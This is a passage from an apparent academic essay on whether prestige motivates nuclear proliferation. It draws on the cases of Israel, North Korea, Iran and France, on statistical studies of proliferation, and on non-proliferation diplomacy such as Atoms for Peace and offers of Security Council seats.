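There is better evidence that Israel's leaders felt pride. Ben-Gurion angrily told the American ambassador, who had questioned him about Dimona, that Israel was not a satellite of America and never would be. He also believed that science could make up for what Israel lacked in land and people. His mixture of fear and confidence resembles Hymans's oppositional nationalism, which does not depend on impressing others.

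Cohen thinks the bomb has a meaning for Israelis beyond its military use. He says it expresses the vow "Never Again", and reports that Israelis regard Ben-Gurion's decision as the wisest any of their prime ministers has made. This supports part of Sagan's norms model, but a symbol of survival is different from a symbol of rank. The bomb would mean just as much to Israelis as a symbol of survival if every other country had one.

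Unlike India's 1974 test, the programme can't have brought politicians much popularity at first, because Eshkol could not campaign on devices he kept secret. The public later came to support the policy, and Cohen writes that Israelis have "fallen in love with" opacity because it gives them deterrence without the drawbacks that other nuclear states face. That is more like satisfaction with a useful policy than pride in nuclear status.

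Calling all of this prestige would change what the word means. Almost any leader who builds a bomb will be proud of it, so under that broader meaning no case could count against the claim that prestige is necessary.

### The price of American support

The 1969 documents clearly support the idea that Israel hid its bomb to keep American backing. Nixon would tolerate the weapons only if they stayed secret, and Israel wanted American jets and diplomatic protection. The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity* reports Cohen's finding that the idea of not openly affirming the bomb came from the Americans. American pressure seems to have had a similar effect on Pakistan. Choi notes that a US law prohibiting aid helped keep Pakistan's programme ambiguous for years.

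If Israel's leaders kept the bomb secret in return for American support, we can conclude only that they valued that support more than whatever they would have gained from display. They may still have wanted some prestige. They may also have expected very little from display, since Cohen reports a long-standing belief in Israel that the world would never grant the country a nuclear status like France's.

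American pressure doesn't fully explain Israel's secrecy. Ben-Gurion and Eshkol had decided against declaring Israel a nuclear power and against a full test before Nixon took office. Earlier American presidents may have influenced them, but they had good reason for secrecy even without American objections. An openly nuclear Israel might have led Arab states to seek their own bombs, or the Soviet Union to give Egypt nuclear protection. Israel is so small that a few nuclear weapons could destroy it, so it would have been worse off in a nuclear Middle East than in one without nuclear weapons.

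Hymans offers a different security explanation, that a state can keep the advantage of surprise by not testing its bomb. He expects this mainly of programmes run by the armed forces, so it is hard to reconcile with Cohen's account, in which civilian scientists ran the Israeli project and the generals were sceptical of it.

None of these replies shows that prestige was one of Israel's reasons for building the bomb. The argument about American support shows at most that secrecy doesn't rule out prestige as a motive. Israel's fear of destruction is well documented and is enough to explain the decision, so Israel remains a good counterexample to the claim that prestige is necessary.

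Israel's case is also unusual. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all once seemed to be taking the same approach, but South Africa disarmed and the others tested openly.

### Claiming the rank without the weapon

*The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (Hamidi, 2025) distinguishes nuclear capability, the technology a state has, from nuclear status, which is whether others recognise it as a nuclear state. Israel has the capability but avoids claiming the status. Other governments have claimed the status before demonstrating the capability.

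| State | Had nuclear weapons? | Claimed to be a nuclear state? |
|---|---|---|
| India from 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| Israel from 1967 | Yes | No |
| North Korea in 2005 | Unproven | Yes |
| Iran, 2006–13 | No | Yes, but not to have weapons |

In February 2005 North Korea's foreign ministry announced that the country had made nuclear weapons for self-defence. The country first tested one in October 2006, and the explosion was probably below one kiloton, the weakest first test in history. Hymans concludes that North Korea was still not a nuclear-weapon state after the test, despite its claim to be one.

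North Korea may have made this claim to gain rank, but it also had a security reason. American intelligence had estimated since the early 1990s that it had one or two bombs, though later evidence suggests this was wrong. Hymans reports that prominent American analysts thought this belief helped to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and not North Korea. If they were right, the belief was already protecting North Korea, even if it had no bombs, and its leaders had good reason to encourage it.

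Iran's claims are better evidence of a wish for status, because its leaders denied wanting a weapon. In 2004 the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said Iran expected to join "the club of nuclear states" but was not seeking nuclear weapons. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared Iran a nuclear state in 2006, when it first enriched uranium, and again in 2010, when it reached 20 per cent enrichment. In 2013 he said the world should treat Iran as a nuclear country, and also mentioned its space programme.

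Hamidi interprets these statements as demands for recognition. They may also have been a bargaining tactic, since a country that could build a bomb can ask for something in return for not building one. Hamidi accepts that this explains part of Iran's behaviour. The statements could also have been meant for voters at home. But a government interested only in safety would have had a reason to keep quiet, because boasting about enrichment while under UN sanctions risked provoking an attack before it had a bomb to deter one.

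Recognition also depends on how other governments respond. Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, finds that international law has no clear test for when a state counts as a nuclear power if it is not one of the five the NPT recognizes. Mishra worries that the United States could give North Korea the legitimacy it wants just by negotiating with it. American officials avoided recognizing Israel as a nuclear power by refusing to say what they knew.

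Iran may have combined publicity with secrecy. Cohen and Burr suggested in early 2025 that it was perhaps copying Israel's strategy of the 1960s by moving close to a weapon without testing one. By then, Iran's leaders had publicised its enrichment programme for two decades while keeping any work on a weapon secret.

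## What large statistical studies show about status

The histories of France, India, Britain and Israel, which all built the bomb, can reveal what some leaders wanted, but not whether governments that want status are generally more likely to build nuclear weapons. Many governments that never tried may have wanted status just as much. Political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of countries, year by year, to see how the builders differed from the rest. They need a figure for each country's status in each year. Frey's reading of Indian newspapers and Hymans's scoring of leaders' speeches would take too long to repeat for a hundred countries, so these studies use cruder measures.

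### How researchers measure status

Status depends on what governments believe about each other's rank. Nobody has surveyed those beliefs worldwide, so researchers use substitute measures, each of which also reflects factors other than status.

| Measure | What it records | What else it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Major-power list | Which states researchers class as great powers | Military and economic strength |
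| Regional power | Whether a state outweighs its neighbours | Size, and rivalry with those neighbours |
| Diplomatic missions received | How many governments send diplomats, and of what rank | Trade, location and disputes over recognition |
| Place in the alliance network | How many allies a state has, and how well connected they are | Shared enemies and the need for protection |
| Status inconsistency | The gap between a state's rank in capability and its rank in recognition | Capability |

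The best-known list of major powers comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on states and wars. Yu (2025), in *Remeasuring Status in the International Relations*, points out that the project chose the major powers by their material strength and their part in great-power wars. From 1950 to 1990 the list consisted of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. A study that uses the list is bound to find that major powers are more likely to have the bomb. These states may have built it to look like great powers, but they also had enemies and could afford it.

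Diplomatic missions are a closer measure of recognition, because other governments decide whether to send them. But Taiwan has very few embassies because China breaks off relations with governments that recognise Taiwan, whatever they think of its achievements.

These measures also record how much status a state has, whereas a theory of motive needs to know how much more its government wants. Status inconsistency is an attempt to measure that. Suppose a state ranks third in military capability but tenth in recognition. Subtracting the second rank from the first gives

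3 − 10 = −7

and the minus sign means that the state gets less recognition than its capabilities suggest. Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Boys and Their Toys*, explain why this should frustrate its leaders. They expect the treatment due to the third-ranked state, while other governments treat them as the tenth.

A state that ranks 93rd in capability and 100th in recognition also scores −7, although few people would call it a slighted great power. The gap also widens when capability grows. If the state in the earlier example had risen from eighth to third in capability, its score would have gone from −2 to −7, and it would also have become better able to build a bomb. If a researcher compares only states with equal capability, the score varies only with recognition, and states with little recognition may want the bomb because they are isolated and have nobody to protect them.

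Findings on whether status inconsistency causes wars depend heavily on how studies measure recognition and which states they compare. Johnson and Shreve report that some early studies found more conflict among slighted states, some found less, and others found no relationship. Later studies measured recognition by a state's position in diplomatic or alliance networks and compared each state with more suitable rivals. They found a stronger link with conflict.

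### How a hazard model works

Many studies of proliferation use a hazard model, which estimates the risk that something will happen in a given year to those it has not yet happened to. Doctors use the same method to study how long patients survive. The usual form is

*h*(*t*|*x*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(*bx*)

Here *x* is 1 for states that get less recognition than expected from their capabilities, and 0 for the rest. The risk that a state without the bomb acquires it in year *t* is *h*(*t*|*x*), and the baseline, *h*₀(*t*), is the risk for states where *x* is 0. The researcher estimates *b* from the data.

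If *b* is 0.7, then exp(0.7) is about 2, so the slighted states have twice the risk. A baseline of 1 per cent a year becomes 2 per cent. But *b* is only an estimate. If its standard error is 0.6, the usual 95 per cent range is

0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.6, or −0.48 to 1.88

and taking the exponential of each end gives a range from about 0.6 to 6.5. The data would then be compatible with a gap in recognition that reduces the risk by more than a third, and with one that multiplies it by more than six.

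A standard error of 0.6 is realistic for nuclear weapons. Ten states have built them, counting South Africa. In a simple comparison of two groups, the standard error is roughly √(1/*m* + 1/*n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of acquisitions in each group. With five in each, it is about 0.63. Including thousands of country-years in which nobody acquired a bomb barely reduces this figure, and halving it would take forty acquisitions.

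Small changes in classification can also change the result. Suppose slighted and satisfied states make up equal shares of the data and five states in each group acquired nuclear weapons, so the risk is the same for both. If another researcher reclassifies two of the satisfied builders as slighted, the count becomes seven to three, and slighted states appear more than twice as likely to build the bomb.

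Researchers disagree about when a state has acquired nuclear weapons. Hymans notes that they traditionally used the state's first nuclear test, but in recent years have increasingly used the point at which it has enough fissile material for a bomb. By the first standard, South Africa was never a nuclear-weapon state, because it never tested a bomb, and Israel may not be one either. Excluding both would leave eight cases.

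### Starting a programme and finishing one

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to the bomb into three stages, which later researchers call exploring, pursuing and acquiring. They analysed these using hazard models and multinomial logit, a method for estimating which of several categories a case will fall into. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's security guarantee, and little integration into the world economy.

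None of the four factors measures status. Threats and missing guarantees fit the security model, and weak economic integration fits Solingen's theory about how rulers stay in power. Economic development is harder to interpret as a motive, because a poor country may want the bomb but be unable to afford it.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke treat having a weapons programme and possessing weapons as separate outcomes. They found that security concerns helped explain both. Technological capability mattered for programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics mattered for possession. They measured status by whether a state was a major power and whether it was a regional power. These measures can show that high-ranking states build the bomb more often, but not that states build it to raise their rank.

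Pursuit and possession of nuclear weapons need separate analysis because a motive may affect only one of them. If a wish for status leads governments to start programmes, but money and engineers determine which programmes finish, a study of possession could miss the effect of status altogether. Studying pursuit also provides more cases, since more states have tried to build the bomb than have succeeded. But it requires judging what governments secretly intended, and Hymans at first misjudged Argentina's intentions.

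A mistake in classifying a country can spread from one study to the next. Gartzke and Kroenig note that most articles in a later collection used or improved on the measures from these two studies. Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, checked their forecasting model against Singh and Way's categories, which they treated as correct. They ran the model on past years to get more cases, because few states were at any stage of proliferation at one time.

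Way and Weeks (2012) argue that earlier studies underestimated the importance of domestic institutions. They expect personalist regimes, in which one leader faces few checks, to have stronger reasons to seek the bomb, including protecting the regime itself, and fewer constraints on doing so. This complicates any test of whether status matters, because a dictator who identifies with the state may also care more about its rank. A link between dictatorship and the bomb could therefore reflect fear of overthrow, a desire for prestige, or the absence of anyone able to object.

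### How well the proposed causes predict

In 2016 Mark Bell, a political scientist, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had identified as significant causes of proliferation. He used three methods, which Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, describe in a reply to his article:

- Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates the effect of a variable alongside many different combinations of the others, to see whether the result survives.
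- Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and then tests its predictions on cases left out.
- Random forests combine many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data, for example by threat and then by wealth. They can find combinations of causes that simpler models miss.

Most of the 31 variables failed to explain proliferation reliably. The models predicted the omitted cases poorly and did little better than an extremely simple model. Seeking or having other weapons of mass destruction, receiving sensitive nuclear assistance, and some measures of threat performed better than the other variables, but none of them directly measures status. Seeking or having other weapons of mass destruction is also more a symptom than a cause, since a government that wants chemical weapons may want nuclear ones for the same reason, whether fear or pride.

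With so few acquisitions, some variables will fit by chance. If a researcher tested 31 variables unrelated to proliferation, we would expect one or two to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test.

Solingen and Malnight agree with much of Bell's criticism but blame part of the failure on bad measures. Solingen's theory is about whether the ruling coalition wants to open the economy, but researchers often test it using trade as a share of the economy. Park Chung-hee adopted a policy of opening South Korea's economy in 1964, when the country still traded very little. A count of embassies could mislead in the same way, because a government with many embassies in its capital may still feel slighted. Solingen has a stake in this argument, since Bell's 31 variables did not include the strength of the ruling coalition.

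No state has joined the nine nuclear-armed states since Bell's article, so later researchers have had no new acquisitions to study. Some recent work doesn't try to measure motives. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists security, domestic politics and status as drivers of secret attempts to build a bomb, but holds them constant to isolate the effect of technology. Its model therefore can't be used to estimate how much status contributes to the baseline hazard, which is 0.05 a year. That rate implies a chance of 1 − exp(−0.05 × 20), or about 63 per cent, of an attempt within twenty years. The rate rises in the model as technology gives states hiding a programme an advantage over those trying to detect it.

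Even with more data, the effect of status would be hard to isolate, because the events that cost a country its rank, such as defeat in war or the loss of an empire, also change its security and domestic politics. France's rank, security and domestic politics all changed after 1940, for example. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains a similar difficulty in studying the treaty, which is that an experimenter would assign countries to it at random, whereas governments choose whether to join.

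### Does having the bomb raise a state's standing?

If nuclear states do gain recognition, it is at least reasonable for a government to expect prestige from the bomb.

Gartzke and Jo's 2009 article on nuclear weapons and disputes between states found that the weapons increase a state's diplomatic status without much affecting whether it fights. FORRT's *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, an entry in an online record of replications, puts the estimated effect on recognition by other states at 0.168, with a standard error of 0.033. The 95 per cent range is about 0.10 to 0.23, which excludes zero. Other researchers got the same figure when they reran the original code on the original data, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether nuclear weapons caused the recognition.

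The main difficulty is that most nuclear states were already prominent. Gartzke and Jo tried to correct for this with an instrument, a factor that affects whether a state builds the bomb but should not affect its standing in any other way. Such factors are hard to find because nearly everything that helps a country build a bomb, such as wealth and scientists, can also win it recognition. Governments also send diplomats to states they fear, so the extra recognition may reflect fear of the bomb more than admiration for it.

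In *Nuclear Proliferation and the Quest for Prestige*, Park and Goulart (2020) ask whether acquiring sensitive nuclear technology raises a state's status, and whether a state that has it gains more status by cooperating with the non-proliferation regime and being seen as a responsible owner. Their abstract describes the planned research but reports no results. Separating the two questions is useful in cases like India's, where a good record on nuclear exports may have raised the country's status as much as its nuclear tests did.

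Some governments seek prestige by doing without the bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *North Korea and the ban treaty* (2017) contrasts states that have tried to join the nuclear club with supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, who associate the bomb with brute force and backwardness. If each group is right about its own audience, a study's estimate of the bomb's average effect on status will depend on whose opinions it counts.

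### Do slighted states buy showy weapons?

Countries buy conventional weapons far more often than they build nuclear ones, so Johnson and Shreve had much more data. They studied arms imports from 1965 to 1999, mainly to compare kinds of non-democratic regime, with democracies as the baseline. They asked whether status symbols made up a larger share of arms imports in states that had less recognition than their military strength suggested.

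They define a status-symbol weapon as one that is costly, conspicuous, attention-getting and exclusive. Their list includes large ships, fighter jets, bombers, combat helicopters, tanks and air defence systems. Some purchases do seem to have been made for display. Indonesia bought tanks although it is an archipelago with terrain unsuited to them. Pakistan wanted the American F-104 fighter, which the US ambassador to India called "extremely costly, hard to fly, and prone to accidents".

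Johnson and Shreve ranked states each year by military power and by their position in the network of defence pacts, then took the difference. The more a state's military rank exceeded its alliance rank, the larger the share of status-symbol weapons in its orders for land weapons, aircraft and ships. At the widest gaps, the share estimated by their model was about 50 per cent for aircraft and 18 per cent each for land weapons and ships. The estimates were much lower for states whose two ranks matched.

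The estimates are much more precise than anything available for nuclear weapons. In one model of land weapons, the coefficient is −0.48, with a standard error of 0.04. This means that when the share is small, widening the gap by one standard deviation multiplies the share by about exp(0.48), or 1.6, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.5 to 1.7. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the study uses five-year moving averages, so neighbouring years share most of their data.

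Security could still explain much of the pattern. A militarily strong state with few allies has to defend itself, and submarines, fighters and air defences are useful for that. Johnson and Shreve controlled for territorial threats in the land and aircraft models, and for the strength of a state's allies in all models. They got similar results when they measured recognition by diplomatic representation instead of alliances, which makes the status explanation more plausible. But their list of status symbols includes many ordinary weapons, so a large share of them is not clear evidence of display.

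Johnson and Shreve found that dictators from the military ("strongmen") bought more status symbols than civilian dictators ("bosses"). They had predicted the opposite, because strongmen should know better what an army needs. They suggest that strongmen may care more about international security, which implies that some of the weapons on their list of status symbols were for fighting.

The study also does not establish whether the purchases brought any recognition. A government that buys a fighter jet for display risks little beyond the price, but one that builds a nuclear bomb may face sanctions or an attack. A wish for status strong enough to affect the decision to buy a jet may therefore be too weak to affect the decision to build a bomb.

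### Does the bomb change how leaders see their country?

In a 2023 memo for the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy hypothesized that having nuclear weapons makes leaders feel more powerful, slightly increases their sense of prestige, and does not make them feel more secure. The reasoning, drawn from psychology, is that people who feel powerful rely more on intuition, which tends to exaggerate threats.

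The memo also reports preliminary results from American foreign policy documents from the Truman through Reagan administrations. Pomeroy used a word-embedding model, which places words used in similar contexts close together. Pomeroy tested whether words for nuclear weapons were closer than words for conventional weapons to three groups of words, expressing power, prestige and security.

The results matched the hypotheses. Discussions of nuclear weapons showed a stronger sense of American power and a slightly stronger sense of prestige, but no difference in the sense of security.

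The evidence about prestige is thin. The word list for prestige consists of "status", "respect" and the stem "prestig-", but officials often write "with respect to" or "the status of the talks" without thinking of rank. The list for power includes "control", which also appears in "arms control". Pomeroy warns that officials may discuss nuclear and conventional weapons in different situations, and that the situation rather than the weapon may explain the difference. The documents also come from a single country, which was already the strongest in the world when it built the bomb.

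Later work moved away from prestige. CISAC's *How the Bomb Shapes Leaders* (2024) announced a talk on whether nuclear weapons increase support for preventive war, with evidence from the Truman and Eisenhower administrations. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy finds, partly from experiments, that a sense of state power makes threats seem greater. If nuclear weapons produce that sense of power, leaders who built the bomb for prestige could come to feel more threatened and then sincerely describe it as necessary for defence.

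### What a null result would mean

Suppose a gap in recognition doubles the risk that a state builds the bomb, and the standard error is 0.6. Only about one study in five would then find a statistically significant effect of status, even though the effect is real and large. Solingen and Malnight, summarising Bell, make the same point about the whole field, that weak correlations do not prove that a proposed cause has no influence.

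A null result can still rule out very large effects. If a study estimated *b* at zero with the same standard error, the 95 per cent range would run from about 0.3 to 3.2 times the baseline risk. That would count against a claim that slighted states are ten times as likely to build the bomb, provided the study measured slights correctly.

An average effect of zero could also result from two real effects that cancel out. In Sagan's account, the desire for status pushed France towards the bomb in the 1950s and Ukraine away from it in the 1990s. A researcher could allow for this by estimating the effect of status separately before and after the NPT opened for signature in 1968. But that would leave only six acquisitions in the first period and four in the second.

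## What nuclear diplomacy has offered states that want standing

Since the 1950s, governments that wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have offered other states reactors, missiles, committee seats and diplomatic recognition. Most of these offers addressed a need for energy or protection. A government that mainly wants rank may be harder to satisfy, because rank is relative and sharing a benefit tends to raise the standing of every state that receives it.

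### Why sharing may not satisfy a wish for rank

Suppose five states score 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1 for nuclear technology, and governments regard any state that scores at least 6 as a member of the nuclear club. The top two could share technology with the other three, or all five could advance together.

| State | At first | 5 more for the lower three | 5 more for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 15 |
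| B | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 1 | 6 | 6 |

If only the lower three gain, C ties with A, and D with B. The leaders lose their lead, which gives them a reason to refuse even though their own scores have not fallen. If everyone gains, the leaders keep their lead and C is still third. But all five states now reach the threshold of 6, so belonging to the club no longer distinguishes any of them.

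The argument applies fully only to a state that cares about nothing but its rank on this scale. E can use its new reactors regardless of what the others have. A government that resented being shut out, but did not mind its rank, would be content once every state was included. The leaders can also share selectively. If they gave 3 points to C alone, C would join a club of three that still excluded D and E.

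States can also be ranked on more than one scale. *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Prosser, 2017), an article about Iran's nuclear ambitions, lists ten kinds of international status, including wealth, scientific achievement, diplomatic recognition and a reputation for defending international rules. Governments disagree about which of these matter, and may promote the ones on which they do well. E could be last in nuclear technology and first as a mediator. Its rank as a mediator would be just as relative, but with ten rankings instead of one, more states can be near the top of at least one.

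### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. The United States also signed agreements with dozens of countries to supply research reactors, fuel and training. Article IV of the NPT later made access to civilian technology part of the bargain for giving up the bomb.

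Nuclear diplomacy offered benefit-sharing, which gave states without a technology access to it or to its gains, often in return for restraint. This was valuable to countries that wanted electricity, medical isotopes or trained physicists. It also had a serious drawback, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Iran bought a small American research reactor, which began operating in Tehran in 1967, and signed the NPT the following year. In the 1970s the shah planned at least twenty reactors. Akbar Etemad, who ran the programme, later said that the shah did not want nuclear weapons but that the programme was meant to keep that option open.

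Civilian technology did carry status for some Iranian leaders. Prosser quotes President Rafsanjani saying in 1996 that a country could not find "its real standing in the world" without peaceful nuclear technology. But when President Ahmadinejad declared Iran a nuclear state ten years later, he was celebrating uranium enrichment, which far fewer countries had mastered than had built reactors. The positional argument would predict this, because a technology that dozens of countries have gives a government little to boast about. Enrichment also brings a country much closer to a bomb, however, so a government that wanted the option of building one would have valued it for that reason too.

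### Polaris and the Multilateral Force

The United States also offered its allies a share in nuclear weapons. In December 1962 President Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, met at Nassau in the Bahamas. Kennedy's government had just cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain was relying on to keep its bombers useful. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead. Britain would build its own submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, but could take them back if its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

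Kennedy offered France similar terms. De Gaulle turned them down at a press conference on 14 January 1963.

The Nassau agreement also endorsed the idea of a jointly owned NATO nuclear force. American officials then promoted a version called the Multilateral Force, in which 25 surface ships would carry 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship would have a crew from several countries, and nobody could fire the missiles without American consent. The main purpose was to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own.

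According to John Brake in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, West Germany sought greater control over American tactical weapons within NATO and briefly explored a joint programme with France. In 1960 its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, said that countries outside the nuclear club were "practically defenseless" without the bomb's deterrent effect. But Britain was unenthusiastic about the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, France was hostile, and the Soviet Union objected to giving West Germans any access to nuclear weapons. President Johnson let the plan lapse at the end of 1964.

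The fleet would probably not have done much for West Germany's rank, because all the participants would have had the same share and the United States would have kept its veto and a huge arsenal. NATO instead set up a Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, where West Germany had a permanent seat and could discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. We can't tell how much the seat contributed to that decision, because the country also had American troops on its territory and a public that, according to Brake, strongly opposed a national bomb.

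### Did de Gaulle refuse for rank or for control?

Kennedy offered France the same formal terms as Britain, and France had been asking for equal treatment. The offer should have appealed to de Gaulle if he had wanted only to rank with Britain.

His stated objections were about practicality and control. France had neither submarines to carry the missiles nor warheads to fit them, so the offer was worth much less to France than to Britain. He also said that putting French weapons in a multilateral force under foreign command would contradict the principle of an independent defence. The right to withdraw them did not reassure him, because he doubted that France could extract them during a nuclear war.

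De Gaulle held this view before he had any offer to refuse. In a 1959 speech quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he argued that France could not remain a state if its defence was "mingled with" something else for long. He did not reject American equipment as such, since France bought American tankers to refuel its bombers without committing to put the bombers under NATO.

Rank could still explain part of the refusal. Kennedy and Macmillan had settled the terms without de Gaulle, so accepting them would have confirmed that France came second. De Gaulle also thought that a great power had to control its own defence, so rank may help explain why control was so important to him. But a government that cared about control for purely military reasons would have raised the same objection about withdrawing weapons in wartime, so control explains the refusal more directly than rank does.

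Macmillan could accept the same arrangement because he saw it differently. Prosser quotes him as saying that Britain's independent force put it "in the position of a Great Power", and the withdrawal clause let him keep calling the force independent. An offer of shared hardware may therefore raise one government's standing in its own eyes and lower another's.

### Offering rank directly

Sagan suggested in 1996 that the United States encourage other sources of prestige for states that might want the bomb. His main example was permanent membership of the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India, on condition that they remained non-nuclear under the NPT. India would have had to join the treaty first.

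This avoids the difficulty with sharing, because a permanent seat would still be a scarce distinction. Three new members would bring the total to eight, out of more than 190 UN members. The distinction would also be clear, since a country either has a permanent seat or doesn't. And adding these members would weaken the association between high rank and the bomb, which is strong while all five permanent members are nuclear powers.

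Because permanent seats are scarce, giving one to a country also slights its rivals. Italy and Pakistan have long campaigned against new permanent members. The condition would also be hard to enforce, since a state with the same powers as the other permanent members could presumably veto its own removal. Japan and Germany were unlikely to build the bomb anyway. India would have been a better test of the offer, but nobody made it, and two years later India conducted a nuclear test. We don't know whether a seat would have been enough for a government that also worried about China and Pakistan.

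Sagan also thought that the nuclear powers could make the bomb less attractive by relying on it less. If the strongest states threaten to use nuclear weapons first, others may conclude that great powers behave this way. He was particularly critical of using nuclear threats to deter chemical and biological attacks. If the United States, with the best conventional forces in the world, says it needs nuclear weapons to deter such attacks, a weaker state facing an enemy with chemical weapons will hardly think its own bomb illegitimate. But America's allies depend on some of these nuclear threats for protection.

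In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, O'Neill likewise advises governments not to answer non-nuclear provocations with nuclear threats. He also advises them not to group nuclear and conventional weapons together, which the Bush administration did in its 2002 review of nuclear policy. Following this advice would protect the taboo against using the bomb, but it would not make a first test less prestigious.

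Other proposals target people inside a government. Sagan suggested offering weapons scientists civilian research and military officers a role in foreign missions such as UN peacekeeping. This work could replace the professional standing that a bomb programme gives them, but it would do little for a president who wanted the country to rank higher.

### When pressure makes defiance prestigious

O'Neill warns that coercion can make defiance prestigious. If so, a country that builds a bomb shows both that its engineers are capable and that it can resist a great power.

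Prosser gives some evidence for this. American restrictions on nuclear exports to Brazil fed a sense of victimhood that nationalists could use. Waldo Stumpf, who oversaw the dismantling of South Africa's bombs, said that American pressure had kept his country out of the NPT for longer. Stumpf may be right, but officials rarely like to admit giving in to foreign pressure. Prosser also cites Russell Leng, who studied 677 attempts by states to influence one another. Leng found that states tend to answer coercion with coercion, and that the most effective approach was to match the other side's coercion and then offer cooperation.

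Pressure sometimes works. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear ambitions under American pressure, and Prosser accepts that pressure can succeed when the target depends heavily on the state applying it. Sanctions also seem to have contributed to Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement. O'Neill's warning therefore applies most to governments that can survive isolation and have an audience that admires them for it.

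### Prestige through restraint

Some governments may gain more standing by doing without the bomb. Prosser argues that this has become common since the 1960s, when the norm against proliferation began to make the bomb a liability for any state that wanted a reputation for diplomacy or for upholding rules. By his count, 31 states have had nuclear ambitions since 1945 and more than 20 of them gave up those ambitions at some point. He describes three routes:

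- An isolated state regains diplomatic contact and comes to see the bomb as an obstacle to more. His examples are South Africa, Libya and South Korea.
- A middle-ranking state wants to be known for mediation, aid and respect for international law, as Sweden did.
- The armed forces lose influence at home, and with them goes the idea that military strength is what earns respect. Brazil is his clearest case.

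South Africa gained the most from its choice to disarm. In June 1990 President de Klerk told parliament that the country must secure "its rightful place in the community of nations". Ending apartheid did far more to achieve this than scrapping six bombs, but keeping them would have made it harder. The wish for acceptance favoured disarmament, as it did in Ukraine a few years later.

States may also hold back from building nuclear weapons simply because they have become more secure. Each of Prosser's routes requires a decline in the state's disputes with others, and in all but two of the past reversals the state's security had measurably improved. He replies that safety isn't enough, since Britain kept its bomb after the Cold War although it faced less danger. But Britain already had an arsenal, and giving one up is different from abandoning a plan to build one. States that became safer but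 kept trying to build a bomb would be a better comparison. Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Prosser counts Argentina among the reversals, whereas Hymans concluded that its military government had never wanted a bomb.

Sanctions are another possible explanation, especially for Libya. Muammar Gaddafi offered to give up his weapons programmes in May 1999, so the invasion of Iraq in 2003 can't have been the original reason. Prosser accepts that the hope of ending sanctions may have helped, but also thinks Gaddafi wanted a new role as a negotiator and peacemaker. Any standing Gaddafi gained did not last. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, which made Libya a discouraging example for other states considering a similar bargain.

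The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, may be a collective attempt to win prestige through restraint. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, although no nuclear-armed state took part. Brake calls it "an exercise in collective status-seeking" that let its supporters present themselves as responsible members of the international community. The supporters gave a different reason in the treaty's preamble, which stresses the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. They could sincerely want to prevent those consequences and also enjoy the credit.

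Restraint also confers little status when nearly every state practises it. Most supporters of the ban treaty could not easily have built a bomb, and a country that abstains is doing the same as more than 180 others. A state gains more distinction if it visibly gives something up, as South Africa did, or leads a campaign.

### When a reward looks like a bribe

A government that accepts a reward for restraint may look as if it has sold its weapons, although Sagan thought the NPT had spared Ukraine this embarrassment. If everyone knows that a state received an honour, such as a council seat, for not building a bomb, they may also see the honour as the result of a successful threat rather than an accomplishment.

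The way around this is to give the honour under a general rule, for something that others already admire, such as a long record of peacekeeping. But then the state would have earned it anyway, so the offer gives it less reason to abstain from nuclear weapons. Rewards can also lead states to conclude that testing pays off, since India got its nuclear agreement with the United States after it had tested weapons rather than as a reward for restraint.

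### Iran since 2017

Prosser used this theory to argue that an Iranian bomb was not inevitable. Iran's leaders thought that their country's history, size and scientific achievements entitled it to more respect than it received. He predicted that recognition and better security together would make Iran more likely to give up its nuclear ambitions, and that isolation and sanctions could strengthen them. He suggested several steps:

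- The United States and Saudi Arabia could offer to restore diplomatic relations.
- Iran could join the World Trade Organization and have a larger part in regional diplomacy.
- The United States and Iran could hold talks to prevent clashes in the Persian Gulf.
- Washington could keep its promises of sanctions relief under the 2015 agreement.

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme but also gave the country a degree of recognition. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it, both for 15 years. In return, the other parties agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions, and Iran kept the right to run 5,060 centrifuges. It therefore retained, on a small scale, the technology its leaders had treated as a sign of rank.

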